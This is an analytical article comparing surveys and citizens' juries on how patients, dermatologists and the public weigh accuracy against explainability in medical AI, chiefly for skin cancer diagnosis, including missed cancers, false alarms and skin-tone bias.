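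Both groups had a positive general attitude to AI. The table gives the main results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Patients (178) | Dermatologists (115) |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of explainability | 27% (26–27%) | 20% (19–21%) |
| Importance of accuracy | 21% (19–22%) | 33% (31–35%) |
| Importance of the other three features together | 52% | 47% |
| Found AI unacceptable if neither physician nor patient could trace it | 42% (34–49%) | 48% (38–57%) |
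| Ruled out AI without case-by-case explanations | 37% (29–44%) | 36% (27–45%) |

The last two rows count people who refused a particular kind of system, and the two groups hardly differ there. The six-point gap on traceability is well within the margin of error for samples this small. More than half of each group did not treat either condition as absolute.

Both groups most wanted the AI to show its criteria together with the image regions it had used. Patients wanted an assessment that both they and their physician could follow. Dermatologists wanted an AI that distinguishes between several kinds of lesion, and they considered melanoma versus nevus, the task most research had addressed, insufficient. Some systems already distinguish several kinds, such as DERM with its seven labels. The AI tested in German clinics in the *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve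 dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (2024) only separated melanoma from everything else, which its developers acknowledge as a limitation.

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026), an article on why so few medical AI systems reach patients, gives the patients' exact importance scores as 26.6% for explainability and 20.6% for accuracy. Achim Hekler is also an author of the survey. Among patients who had used AI before, the gap was wider, at 29.5% and 16.0%.

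### Do patients put explanation first?

If all five features mattered equally, each would score 20%. Patients' score for explainability was about 7 points above that, and dermatologists' score for accuracy was 13 points above. Patients' score for accuracy and dermatologists' score for explainability were both almost exactly 20%, which does not indicate indifference.

Taken literally, the patients' scores mean that the average patient valued moving from the lowest to the highest level of explainability more than moving from "worse than the average dermatologist" to "better". Patients would be unlikely to choose this way if they believed a worse AI would miss many more melanomas, but they had no way of knowing how many it would miss. Accuracy had only three levels, all relative to the average dermatologist, so "worse" could mean one more missed cancer in a thousand or one in five. A patient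 who imagined a slightly weaker AI with a physician checking it could reasonably care more about the explanation.

*Digital Natives' Preferences on Mobile Artificial Intelligence Apps for Skin Cancer Diagnostics* (2021) reports an earlier survey by the same DKFZ group, which gave accuracy in percentages. The researchers recruited 728 people under 35 through social media in March and April 2020. The 484 who liked the idea of such an app compared versions described by seven features. If all seven mattered equally, each would have a 14.3% share of the total importance.

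| Feature of the app | Importance |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.4% |
| Field of application | 17.6% |
| Data storage | 17.4% |
| Receipt of diagnosis | 15.0% |
| Explainability | 13.3% |
| Data usage | 9.8% |
| Data processing | 6.5% |

Accuracy ranked first in every subgroup the researchers examined, and explainability ranked fifth. The value of the app rose by 6.4 units when accuracy went from 80% to 85%, and by 28.7 units when it went from 85% to 90%, possibly because 90% sounds like a good grade. The 2024 survey did not include accuracy figures. More respondents ruled out apps with an accuracy of 65% or less (37.0%) than apps that gave no background on how they reached a decision (20.7%).

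The 2021 survey can't settle the matter. Its respondents had a median age of 24, most had probably never had a suspicious mole, and the researchers asked only those who already liked the idea. Patients in a skin clinic might well care more about explanation than healthy young adults do. But the different accuracy levels could equally explain the reversal, and nobody has tested both sets of levels on the same people.

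The 27% is also hard to interpret because of how the levels of explainability were defined. At the lowest level, the AI does not explain individual cases, and a clinical trial failed to show that it attends to biologically relevant structures. Many people would take the failed trial as a warning that the AI might be unreliable, perhaps because it has learned to react to pen marks or rulers in the pictures. Some of the weight respondents gave to explainability may therefore reflect a wish for evidence that the AI works, which is close to a wish for accuracy. The letter doesn't report part-worths for the five levels, which would show how much respondents valued a successful trial over a failed one and how much they valued an explanation for each patient.

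The refusals have the same problem, because the letter doesn't make clear whether the 37% of patients who ruled out AI without case-by-case explanations refused both of the bottom levels or only the one with the failed trial. It also doesn't give the number of patients who refused an AI that performed worse than the average dermatologist, so we can't tell whether patients treat explanation as a stricter condition than accuracy.

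Explainability also had five levels, while accuracy had three. Features with more levels tend to score higher, so some of the patients' 6-point gap may be due to the survey's design.

### The overlap with traceability

Explainability and traceability overlap, because an AI that gives no explanation is hard to trace. Patients who wanted to understand the result could express this through either feature, so their 27% for explainability may understate that wish.

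The published figures allow a rough estimate of the combined weight of explainability and traceability. Accuracy and explainability were the two most important features, so none of the other three can have scored above patients' 20.6% for accuracy. Those three shared 52.8%, so traceability had at least 11.6%, the amount left if the other two each had 20.6%. Explainability and traceability together therefore had between 38% and 47% of the patients' weight, roughly twice as much as accuracy. By the same reasoning, dermatologists gave them between 27% and 40%, compared with 33% for accuracy.

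This seems to strengthen the case for explanation, but the result also depends heavily on which features the researchers chose. Two of the five were about understanding the AI, and one was about how often it is right. If they had split accuracy into missed cancers and false alarms, its combined weight would probably have risen too.

The overlap could also have confused respondents. Without restrictions on combinations, the software might offer an AI that displays its criteria and image regions but that neither physician nor patient can follow. The researchers barred unrealistic combinations in the 2021 survey but don't say in the letter whether they did so again.

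### Comparing the groups

The fifth feature was different for patients and dermatologists, so their percentages are not strictly comparable. The ratio between two features is a better comparison, because the fifth feature changes both percentages in about the same proportion. Accuracy had about 0.8 times the weight of explainability for patients and 1.65 times for dermatologists. That difference is too large to come from the fifth feature alone, so the two groups probably wanted different things.

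One reason could be that dermatologists can check the AI's answer against their own judgement of a lesion, and mainly need it to be right when they are unsure. Patients can't check the answer this way, so an explanation may be the only part of it they can assess. The survey did not test this idea.

The averages also hide differences among patients. The patients' confidence interval is much wider for accuracy than for explainability. If the researchers calculated the intervals as they had in 2021, a wider interval means that individual scores varied more, by around 10 percentage points from person to person for accuracy and no more than about 6 for explainability. Accuracy seems to have mattered a lot to some patients and very little to others, while nearly everyone gave explanation a fair amount of weight.

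The figures for patients with AI experience point to such a split. Hekler and Buettner don't say how many patients had used AI, but the two groups' scores, weighted by group size, must average to the overall scores. If a quarter had used it, the rest would have scored about 25.6% for explainability and 22.1% for accuracy. If half had, the rest would have scored 23.7% and 25.2%. So patients without AI experience might have put accuracy first, which would be the case if more than about 44% of all patients had used AI.

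These figures also don't show that using AI makes people want explanations. Patients who had tried AI may have been younger, better educated or more inclined to look into things for themselves. If using AI does have that effect, today's patients would lean further towards explanation than those surveyed, because far more of them have used AI.

### Who answered and who asked

Many respondents had had melanoma themselves. Haggenmüller and colleagues acknowledge that these people's views may differ from the general population's, and recommend that future studies recruit patients with other skin cancers or none. It is hard to say whether this shifted the results towards accuracy or towards explanation. Someone who has had melanoma knows the harm a missed one can do, which should favour accuracy, but has also had many consultations and may have learned to ask for reasons. Two members of Melanom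 Info Deutschland, a melanoma patients' organisation, co-wrote the paper.

The 63% response rate is high for a survey of this kind and makes the sample less self-selected than one gathered through social media, though those who didn't answer may have been less interested in AI. The dermatologists may also have been closer to the project than most of their colleagues. The letter lists 41 collaborators but doesn't describe their roles. An undated DKFZ invitation to newer surveys, EDF's *Survey on AI for melanoma diagnostics in children, adolescents and young adults*, offers participants credit as collaborators. If the 2024 team gave credit the same way, up to a third of the dermatologists who answered would be named in the publication.

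The letter gives no dates for the fieldwork, but the survey is part of Sarah Haggenmüller's doctoral thesis, *The Skin Classification Project*. The Heidelberg library record dates the thesis to 2023, although she defended it in May 2025. The responses were therefore probably collected by 2023, when most patients had little experience of AI that answers questions and gives reasons.

The study was publicly funded, mainly by the German health ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg, and according to the paper the funders had no influence on it. The senior author, Titus Brinker, declared that he owns Smart Health Heidelberg, a company that develops mobile apps. His team has also developed an AI dermatoscope, and surveys of patients and dermatologists were part of the groundwork for it, according to the health-industry portal Gesundheitsindustrie BW. A developer gains if people accept AI,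 and one with an explainable system to offer could also gain from a finding that many people refuse systems that can't explain themselves. Some of the survey's authors also co-authored a 2024 study of an explainable AI for melanoma. These interests are no reason to doubt the numbers, but they may have influenced which features the team thought worth including.

### How the authors and others have used the results

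The paper concludes that AI systems need to do more than perform better. It contrasts the preferences measured in the survey with the research of the time, which was mostly about performance, for instance in competitions to classify skin images. It also identifies a difficulty, which is that current systems cannot fully explain their answers. In the summary of the thesis, Haggenmüller likewise writes that research must go beyond improving performance and focus more on explainability.

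Explanation mattered to both patients and dermatologists, and more than a third of each group refused to do without it. A developer who focused only on accuracy would lose those people. But accuracy was by far the most important feature for dermatologists, who would be the ones using such a system. The survey also gives no reason to think that patients would accept more missed cancers in exchange for an explanation, since missed cancers were not part of the options.

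Hekler and Buettner go a little further and write that patients ranked explainability higher than accuracy. They contrast this with British citizens' juries, in which 86–92% preferred the more accurate system when they had to choose between accuracy and explanation in healthcare. They conclude that preferences depend heavily on context and need more research. The difference in method may matter just as much, because the jurors faced a direct choice, whereas the German percentages depend on three vague levels of accuracy and five detailed levels of explainability.

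German patients also disagreed about this in focus groups on AI in radiology. *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* reports that some participants saw no problem in an AI whose workings nobody can see, as long as it had been proved to perform better, while about as many disagreed. This fits the skin cancer survey, where somewhat under half of each surveyed group insisted on a traceable AI.

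The letter ends with the expectation that meeting these wishes will be pivotal for getting AI into clinics. That is plausible, but a survey of stated preferences can't show it, and acceptance of AI doesn't guarantee that it benefits patients. In *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics*, Ocker-Serger, Livingstone and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies that had looked beyond technical performance. Only one had observed a direct effect on how doctors managed their patients. They accept that explanations may strengthen confidence, but note that this does not establish better outcomes for patients. Dirk Schadendorf co-wrote both the review and the survey.

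## Surveys on medical AI in general and why their answers differ

Researchers have also asked about accuracy and explanation in medical AI in general, and their results conflict at least as much as those of the two German skin cancer surveys. Members of two British citizens' juries overwhelmingly chose the more accurate system for medical decisions. In a Danish survey, accuracy ranked fourth out of six features, and most hospital patients in a survey covering 43 countries preferred an AI whose reasoning they could follow. Part of the conflict comes from the options respondents had to choose between, but the rest is harder to explain.

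### Two citizens' juries

A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people, selected to resemble the population, who hear from experts for several days before answering a policy question. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two such juries, which met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members and met for five days to decide whether AI should have to explain itself if that makes its decisions less accurate.

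Thirty-six jurors compared three systems. The first was less accurate than human experts, but anyone could trace all of its reasoning. The second was as accurate as the experts and showed which factors mattered, but not how they affected the result. The third, a deep learning system, was more accurate than the experts but gave no explanation. Jurors voted in four scenarios: diagnosing a stroke, matching a donated kidney to a patient, shortlisting job applicants, and judging whether an offender will reoffend. The table shows their votes.

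| Scenario | Less accurate, fully explained | Expert level, partly explained | More accurate, unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 (86%) |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 (92%) |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 (25%) |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 (22%) |

Jurors who chose accuracy in the medical scenarios mostly talked about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. One compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came up. Another said that stroke patients don't usually ask how doctors made the diagnosis. 28% of jurors thought it at least fairly important for a stroke patient to get an explanation, and 36% thought so for a kidney patient, but most of these jurors still voted for the system that gave no explanation.

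The contrast with the other two scenarios is hard to interpret because the witnesses differed. Those in the medical scenarios included people whom the AI's decisions would affect, such as a patient waiting for a kidney, while those in the other two were people who would use the systems, such as recruitment agency staff. A kidney patient's testimony could easily make accuracy seem urgent, and no job applicant or defendant gave evidence of the same kind. The organisers also set the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, so the levels don't reflect how much accuracy is really lost when a system has to explain its decisions. Van der Veer and colleagues accept that sometimes none is lost, because a simple model can be as accurate as a complex one.

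### Surveys in which explanation came out ahead

Later in 2021, *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues) reported nearly the opposite result from a choice survey of 1,027 Danish adults. The sample was designed to represent the adult population, and 61% of those invited completed the survey. Respondents first read that AI had proved quite good at diagnosis, that it sometimes makes errors or treats patients unfairly, and that its answers can be hard to explain. They then made 12 choices, each between three AI systems for hospitals, with a "None of these" option. The table gives the part-worths of the worst and best levels in brackets.

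| Feature | Worst level | Best level | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the decision | AI system (−1.90) | Physician (1.90) | 46.8% |
| Explanation | None available (−0.84) | As explainable as a physician's decision (1.11) | 27.3% |
| Discrimination | Not tested for bias (−0.60) | Tested for bias (0.60) | 14.8% |
| Performance | As good as a physician (−0.32) | Significantly better (0.27) | 6.6% |
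| Task | Planning treatment (−0.12) | Diagnosis (0.12) | 3.0% |
| Severity of disease | Mild and very severe (−0.06) | Mild only (0.06) | 1.5% |

The worst AI in the survey performed as well as a physician. Ploug and colleagues left out anything weaker because they thought hospitals were unlikely to introduce it, and they acknowledge that including it would probably have increased the weight people gave to performance. The 6.6% therefore measures how much people want an AI to outperform physicians. It doesn't show how they would react to one that misses more diagnoses than a physician does.

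When the part-worths are added, an AI that performs significantly better than a physician but gives no explanation scores −0.84 + 0.27 = −0.57. An AI that only matches a physician's performance and explains less than a physician does scores almost the same, −0.27 − 0.32 = −0.59. So respondents valued getting some explanation instead of none about as much as a significant gain in performance. They valued explanation equal to a physician's much more, and an AI that offers it scores 0.79 even if it performs no better than a physician. That standard may not be very demanding, because physicians' own explanations are limited. Ploug and colleagues concede that one can infer little from the wording about what kind of explanation people want.

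A 2025 survey of 596 people in Singapore, *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, reused the Danish features. Responsibility again ranked first. That could mean Danes and Singaporeans want similar things, or that the same set of features tends to produce the same ranking. The researchers warn that features chosen for the Danish population might not suit Singapore.

The largest survey put the trade-off in a single question. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, collected questionnaires from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals between February and November 2023. One question asked patients to suppose that an AI makes a diagnosis, and to say which of two kinds they would prefer:

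- "A high degree of accuracy, the decision path is clearly comprehensible (explainable AI)", which 70.2% chose
- "A higher accuracy, the decision path however, is not comprehensible", which 29.8% chose

A majority on every continent chose the comprehensible AI, from 63% in Asia to 81% in South America. Busch and colleagues read this as a preference for explainable AI even if it is somewhat less accurate. The wording supports that reading only for a small loss of accuracy, because respondents chose between "high" and "higher" accuracy and weren't told how many more diagnoses the comprehensible AI would miss. It was also the only option with an approving label, "explainable AI", which may have attracted some votes.

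Another question in the same survey described an AI about as accurate as doctors. Of those who answered, 72.9% wanted AI and physicians to make the diagnosis together, with the physician deciding, while 4.4% wanted the AI to make it alone. The survey used a convenience sample. Hospital staff handed out the forms or displayed them in places such as waiting rooms, and about half of the forms came from radiology departments. The percentages therefore describe patients willing to fill in a form and may not hold for hospital patients in general.

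### An American survey about a rash

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, ran the choice survey closest to dermatology. Between 11 December 2024 and 1 January 2025, 3,000 US adults imagined having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In the scenario, a booth at a medical facility photographs the rash and an AI gives an initial diagnosis. Respondents chose between two such visits six times and rated their trust in each diagnosis from 1 to 5, which covered 36,000 visit descriptions in all. The survey didn't vary whether the AI explained its diagnosis, so it can't show what people would give up for an explanation.

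The visits differed in the AI's performance, the data used to train it, whether a clinician was present, and whether the US regulator (the Food and Drug Administration, FDA), the Mayo Clinic and the local hospital had approved it. The researchers published their analysis plan before collecting the data.

They report average marginal component effects, a different measure from the part-worths and importances of the German and Danish surveys. The effect of having a clinician present is:

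effect = share of visits with a clinician that respondents chose − share of visits without one that they chose

The difference can be read this way because the researchers assigned the features at random. Visits with and without a clinician had the same mix of AI performance, approvals and training data on average, so they differed systematically only in whether a clinician was present. "Marginal" means that the effect is averaged over all those mixes, and "component" means that it concerns one feature of the visit.

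| Change in the visit | Effect on being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI as good as a GP, instead of worse | 0.191 |
| AI as good as a specialist, instead of worse than a GP | 0.248 |
| AI better than a specialist, instead of worse than a GP | 0.325 |
| Clinician present, instead of absent | 0.184 |
| AI trained on representative data, instead of no information | 0.119 |
| FDA approval, instead of none | 0.111 |
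| Mayo Clinic certification, instead of none | 0.111 |
| Local hospital certification, instead of none | 0.078 |

These effects are in percentage points. Respondents chose one visit from each pair, so they chose half of all visits. If half the visits had a clinician, an effect of 0.184 means that respondents chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without. Bracic and colleagues describe this as being "18.4% more likely" to choose the visit, which is easy to misread as a relative increase. The relative increase is about 45%. If all four levels of AI performance appeared equally often, respondents chose about 31% of the visits in which the AI was worse than a GP and 63% of those in which it was better than a specialist.

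Respondents also explained their first choice in a sentence, most often mentioning the AI's performance (25.7%) and then the clinician's presence (22.7%), which matches the estimated effects. Learning that an AI had been trained on mostly white, male and wealthy patients put respondents off no more than learning nothing about its training data. Perhaps they already assumed the data was skewed, or didn't see how it would affect them.

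Average effects don't have to add up to 100%, so unlike relative importance, they don't automatically shrink when researchers add a feature to the survey. But they still depend on which levels the survey includes. The 0.325 for performance starts from an AI that is worse than a GP. If the researchers had left that level out, as Ploug and colleagues left out any AI worse than a physician, the largest remaining step would be from GP level to better than a specialist. That step is 0.325 − 0.191 = 0.134, which is less than the 0.184 for a clinician. The same answers would then suggest that people care more about having a clinician there than about performance, assuming that removing a level wouldn't change how people chose among the rest.

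The rash was also fairly mild, and the scenario did not involve possible cancer. Bracic and colleagues expect the weights to differ for conditions with other levels of risk. It is also unclear how respondents interpreted the clinician's presence. The researchers intended it to represent someone who oversees the AI's decision, but respondents read only that a clinician was present, and some may have wanted a person to talk to.

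### The review of choice surveys

The 2026 review by Zhang and colleagues of choice surveys on health AI helps show whether the Danish ranking is typical. It grouped features into categories such as effectiveness, which includes accuracy and other measures of how well a system works. Effectiveness ranked first in 17 of 30 applications, but four of those 17 come from a single Australian survey with four scenarios, which makes its lead slightly less impressive.

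Explanation appeared in 11 of the review's 27 studies. Ten of these also included effectiveness, which ranked first in eight. Responsibility ranked first in the other two, the Danish and Singaporean surveys. Explanation ranked first only in a South African survey of 300 people, which did not include effectiveness, and it ranked last in a survey of 396 Chinese patients. The review covers neither the 2024 German survey nor the one by Bracic and colleagues.

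This is fairly strong evidence that people usually give accuracy more weight when a survey includes both. But the review also warns that the range of values a survey offers for each feature can affect the results. In one Chinese survey, accuracy ran from 60% to 100%, while the time to a diagnosis varied only between 0 and 30 minutes. Few respondents would accept an AI that is wrong four times in ten to save half an hour. If many researchers chose wide ranges for accuracy, that would inflate its lead across the whole review.

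Zhang and colleagues also scored each study against DIRECT, a 26-item checklist for reporting choice surveys. Studies reported 84% of the items on average, ranging from 50% to 100%. Only 14 of the 27 studies reported on randomisation and only 10 reported which effects their design could identify, and both items matter for this question. The checklist assesses only reporting, so a study with gaps may still have been done well, but readers can't check.

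### Why the answers differ

The best-supported explanation is that people answer differently when they have to give something up. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested this in seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and Britain. In one, 261 Americans rated how important it was for an AI to be explainable when it was 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% accurate. The applications included allocating vaccines and making hiring decisions. The average rating was at least 3.7 out of 5 at every level of accuracy, and only slightly lower for the more accurate systems. In another study of the same applications, 1,344 Americans moved a slider between a completely accurate AI that explained nothing and a completely explainable AI that was not at all accurate. They leaned towards accuracy.

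The lean toward accuracy was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many people put the slider near the middle or on the explanation side. That is surprising, since the explanation end stood for a useless system. Nussberger and colleagues also note that their definition of accuracy mentioned mistakes, which may have made accuracy more attractive. Both samples matched the US population in age, gender and race, so a difference in who answered is unlikely to explain the change. None of the five applications in these two studies was a medical diagnosis.

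This accounts for surveys in which doctors or patients simply say that they want explanations. In one cited by van der Veer and colleagues, 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but the question didn't mention any loss of accuracy. That reason doesn't account for the answers in the Danish survey or those of the hospital patients, who had to weigh accuracy against explanations.

The range of accuracy is a good explanation for the Danish survey's results. The recalculated American results show how much can depend on a single bad accuracy level, and Ploug and colleagues expected the same effect in their own survey. A preference for explanation among AIs that are all at least as good as a physician is compatible with the jurors' votes, because the fully explained system in the juries was worse than human experts. But the range can't explain everything, because the 2024 German survey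 included an AI worse than the average dermatologist and patients still gave explanation more weight.

Whether accuracy is given as a number or as a comparison seems to matter less than one might expect. Bracic and colleagues used only comparisons, and performance still had the largest effect. As in the 2024 German survey, though, respondents had to guess how big the differences were. Ploug and colleagues decided against percentages because people may find them hard to understand and take them as more precise than they are. No study here randomly assigned respondents from one sample to see either numbers or comparisons, so the effect of the wording alone is unknown.

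The amount of accuracy people had to give up probably matters more. Hospital patients gave up the difference between "high" and "higher" accuracy, while jurors who wanted a full explanation had to accept a system below expert level instead of one above it. In a study by Benda and colleagues, cited by Hekler and Buettner, 57.8% of participants were uncomfortable with an unexplained AI that was more than 98% accurate, and 76.6% with one that was 90% accurate. Higher accuracy therefore made up for the missing explanation for about a fifth of participants, but more than half were still uncomfortable. However, people can be uncomfortable with an unexplained system and still choose it over a less accurate one, as many jurors presumably did. To show that the size of the loss in accuracy explains the conflict between studies, researchers would have to vary that loss while keeping the explanation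 the same, and find the point where people switch.

The most obvious difference between the juries and the surveys is deliberation. Jurors questioned experts for days, while survey respondents read a few lines. The jurors' published votes on the three systems were all taken after the discussions, so they don't show whether becoming informed led the jurors to choose accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues' participants, who had no hearings, also leaned towards accuracy. Deliberation or the witnesses may have strengthened the jurors' preference.

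It is also unclear how the clinician's role affects the trade-off between explanation and accuracy. People clearly want a clinician involved, since responsibility had nearly half the weight in the Danish survey and a clinician's presence had a large effect in the American one. The German patients may have been readier to put explanation ahead of accuracy because they knew a physician would decide. But patients might also care less about an explanation from the AI if they can leave the explaining to a physician. Jurors in the kidney scenario thought this way, accepting an unexplained match but seeing it as the doctor's job to tell patients and answer their questions.

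Only one study has come close to testing whether explanation matters more to people when the AI is responsible for the decision. Nussberger and colleagues described AI systems that either made a recommendation to a person or decided on that person's behalf, and participants rated explanation about equally important in both cases. They gave these ratings without having to weigh explanation against accuracy. Ploug and colleagues varied both responsibility and explanation, so their data might show whether one affects the importance of the other, but they report only a separate weight for each.

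Judging by what jurors said, the purpose of an explanation also differs between scenarios. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time, and an offender can use it to change their behaviour or challenge a biased decision. Jurors who wanted some explanation in the medical scenarios had similar reasons, such as helping a patient avoid a second stroke. High stakes alone can't explain the difference between the scenarios, because a wrong decision in criminal justice is also very serious. In Nussberger and colleagues' studies, higher stakes made people rate explanation as more important, but also made them favour accuracy more strongly when they had to choose between the two.

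Some jurors also doubted that accuracy means much in criminal justice. One didn't believe that an AI could work out whether someone might reoffend, and another thought the data too subjective for accuracy to matter. People who don't trust an accuracy figure have little reason to give up an explanation for a higher one. In skin cancer, doctors can check many of the AI's answers with a biopsy, so patients may find the figure more believable and rely on it more readily, though this is conjecture. Patients who get a benign result usually have no biopsy. They are told to keep watching the spot, and an explanation of what the AI saw could be of practical use to them in a way it wouldn't be after a correct stroke diagnosis.

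## A British study on missed cancers and skin tone

The surveys described so far mostly treated accuracy as a single feature, given as a percentage or as a comparison with a doctor. In September 2026 the *British Journal of Cancer* published a UK choice survey that looked specifically at missed cancers, and also at skin tone. Owain Jones, a GP and lecturer at the University of Bristol, led the study with colleagues at four other universities. This account relies on the University of Bristol's news statement, *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026), which ranks the main results but does not give part-worths or levels.

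### What respondents chose

More than 2,300 GPs, patients and members of the public chose between AI tools for detecting skin cancer in primary care. The tools differed in accuracy, cost, where people would use them, whether clinical guidelines recommended them, and the range of skin tones developers had built and tested them on. All of these influenced people's choices, but accuracy mattered by far the most. All groups cared most about avoiding missed cancers, and GPs gave this even more weight than patients and the public did.

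Respondents also strongly supported developing and testing AI on a wide range of skin tones, much as Americans in the rash survey favoured representative training data. They preferred tools that health professionals use in GP surgeries to tools patients use alone at home, because there they could still speak to a clinician about the lesion.

Accuracy is another reason to prefer the doctor's surgery. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, pooled studies of skin AI and found an area under the curve of 0.90 in specialist clinics, 0.85 in community care and 0.81 with smartphones. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (2026) tested four consumer apps, including ChatGPT, and found that on average they missed more than half of the malignant lesions. Newer versions of these apps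 may do better.

Accuracy mattered most to respondents, as in most other choice surveys on health AI. But without knowing the levels used for each feature, we can't tell how much of that lead comes from the range of accuracy on offer. Explanation isn't among the features the university lists, so the survey can't show whether people would accept a few more missed cancers from an AI that explains its results.

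### What 29 people said in interviews

The survey's features closely match the concerns people raised in the same group's earlier interviews, which probably helped shape the survey. *User and Developer Views on Using AI Technologies* describes 29 interviews that Jones conducted over Zoom between September 2022 and May 2023. The participants were six members of the public, five patients who had had skin cancer, six GPs, three nurse practitioners, four dermatologists and five AI researchers. Jones and a colleague listed the recurring ideas in the first five transcripts. Jones then marked where these came up in the other transcripts and added new ones to the list.

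Interviews like these can show what worries people but not how much each worry matters to them. The sample was also skewed towards supporters of AI. The team wanted at least one critic in each group, but only one of the 29 participants disapproved of using AI to help diagnose skin cancer in primary care, and 25 approved or strongly approved. All but one of the participants had a higher qualification, and only one of the patients had had melanoma.

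The groups disagreed most about where AI belongs.

| Group | Where AI should go | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and public | With patients, as a better first check than a web search, or with the GP | Losing the chance to ask a clinician questions |
| GPs | Mostly with GPs | AI elsewhere could undermine their role as gatekeepers |
| Nurse practitioners | With GPs and nurses | Patients' own photos vary in quality |
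| Dermatologists | Unsure; some saw a use for high-risk patients between appointments | GPs could lose skills, and training them might work better |
| Academic AI researchers | With a clinician | Patients could be falsely reassured |
| Commercial AI researchers | With patients, if accurate enough | Too many people could end up seeing a doctor |

Only one GP and two dermatologists mentioned using AI to sort patients after a GP has referred them, which is what DERM does in English hospitals.

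All groups worried about missed cancers. Patients and members of the public wanted very high accuracy so that the AI would not give false reassurance. Health professionals suggested that the AI focus on recognising common harmless growths, which they thought would be safer than looking for cancer. Patients and GPs cared most about melanoma, but some members of the public who had relatives or friends with more common skin cancers wanted the AI to cover those too. Several participants proposed a middle category for uncertain lesions, which a clinician would re-examine or monitor.

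Health professionals also worried about false alarms, because an AI with low specificity could overload clinics that are already short of staff. Few people in the other groups raised this, but one AI researcher said that finding more cancers by sending huge numbers of people to doctors would make things worse for the health system.

The AI researchers were the most critical of the data, saying that developers often train on small collections of images that contain errors and don't represent the population. One described a vicious circle in which few people with dark skin use the company's app, so the company gets few pictures of dark skin and can't prove that the app works on it. GPs and patients assumed that an AI would keep learning once in use, but DERM's algorithm is fixed, according to NICE.

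Patients and members of the public often said they didn't understand the regulatory process, but patients wanted someone independent to confirm the AI's accuracy. Health professionals worried that the rules were weaker than those for medicines, and GPs asked who would be legally responsible for a mistake. AI researchers thought that sensitivity and specificity alone were a poor guide to whether a system is ready for the clinic.

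Explanation came up only briefly. AI researchers argued that people shouldn't distrust AI just because it is a "black box", since doctors prescribe many medicines without knowing how they work. GPs and nurse practitioners liked the idea of an AI that highlights the visual features of cancer, because they could learn from it.

### Missed cancers and false alarms

Accuracy combines two kinds of error that harm different people. A missed cancer harms the patient who has it. In the US, more than 99% of people with an early melanoma survive five years, compared with 74% once it has reached the lymph nodes and 35% once it has spread to distant organs. A false alarm worries a healthy person, may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, and takes up a dermatologist's time, which delays other patients. NHS dermatology had a backlog of 441,000 referrals in July 2024, and NICE's committee heard how delays affect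 people with conditions such as psoriasis.

GPs gave missed cancers even more weight than either group of patients did. The university doesn't offer a reason, but it may be because a GP who reassures someone who turns out to have melanoma may be blamed or sued, whereas hospitals do much of the extra work that a false alarm causes.

There is a standard way to put a number on the trade-off. Suppose a doctor takes a biopsy whenever the chance of melanoma is at least p. At exactly p, the doctor should be indifferent between the two options, so that:

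p × harm of a missed melanoma = (1 − p) × harm of an unnecessary biopsy

At a threshold of p, one missed melanoma is as bad as (1 − p)/p unnecessary biopsies. The published report of PROVE-AI, *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis* (2023), gives the example of a 5% threshold, where the ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19. It treats thresholds from 2% to 20% as relevant, and the ratio falls from 49 to 4 over that range.

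A range this wide can change which setting of an AI is better. In the first section's example, the stricter threshold missed one extra cancer for every 27 people it spared a false alarm. If each false alarm meant a biopsy, a person with a ratio of 19 would choose the stricter threshold and a person with a ratio of 49 would choose the cautious one, even if accuracy mattered most to both.

The ratio also depends on the type of cancer. The PROVE-AI analysis left out 22 basal and squamous cell carcinomas, which are harmful but not melanomas. According to *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* (2023), the trade-off varies with the cancer and with the judgement of doctors and patients, and developers rarely consider these preferences when training an AI. A choice survey can measure them if it varies missed cancers and false alarms separately. The Bristol statement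 doesn't report how many false alarms respondents would accept to avoid one missed cancer, which a developer would need to know to set a threshold.

DermaSensor, a light-scattering device that US family doctors can use, shows that putting missed cancers first can lead to many false alarms. It had 95.5% sensitivity in its main trial but only 20.7–32.5% specificity, according to *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis*, so it flagged up to four in five of the harmless lesions that doctors had found suspicious. The Bristol researchers want developers to reduce missed cancers without adding to the health service's workload. That requires better AI, because changing the threshold for flagging a lesion reduces one type of error but increases the other.

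### How an average can hide worse results on dark skin

People from Black and Asian ethnic groups receive fewer than one in 200 of the UK's skin cancer diagnoses, according to figures that stakeholders gave NICE. An AI that caught 95% of the cancers in everyone else but missed every cancer in these groups would still have an overall sensitivity of about 94.5%. Nobody could see the problem from that figure.

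Real differences are much smaller than this, but most studies do find one. Researchers usually sort patients by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (the lightest skin) to type VI (the darkest). Across six studies that reported results by skin type, Tjiu and Lu found a pooled area under the curve of 0.89 for types I–III and 0.82 for types IV–VI. That measure combines missed cancers and false alarms, so it doesn't show whether people with darker skin had more of one or both.

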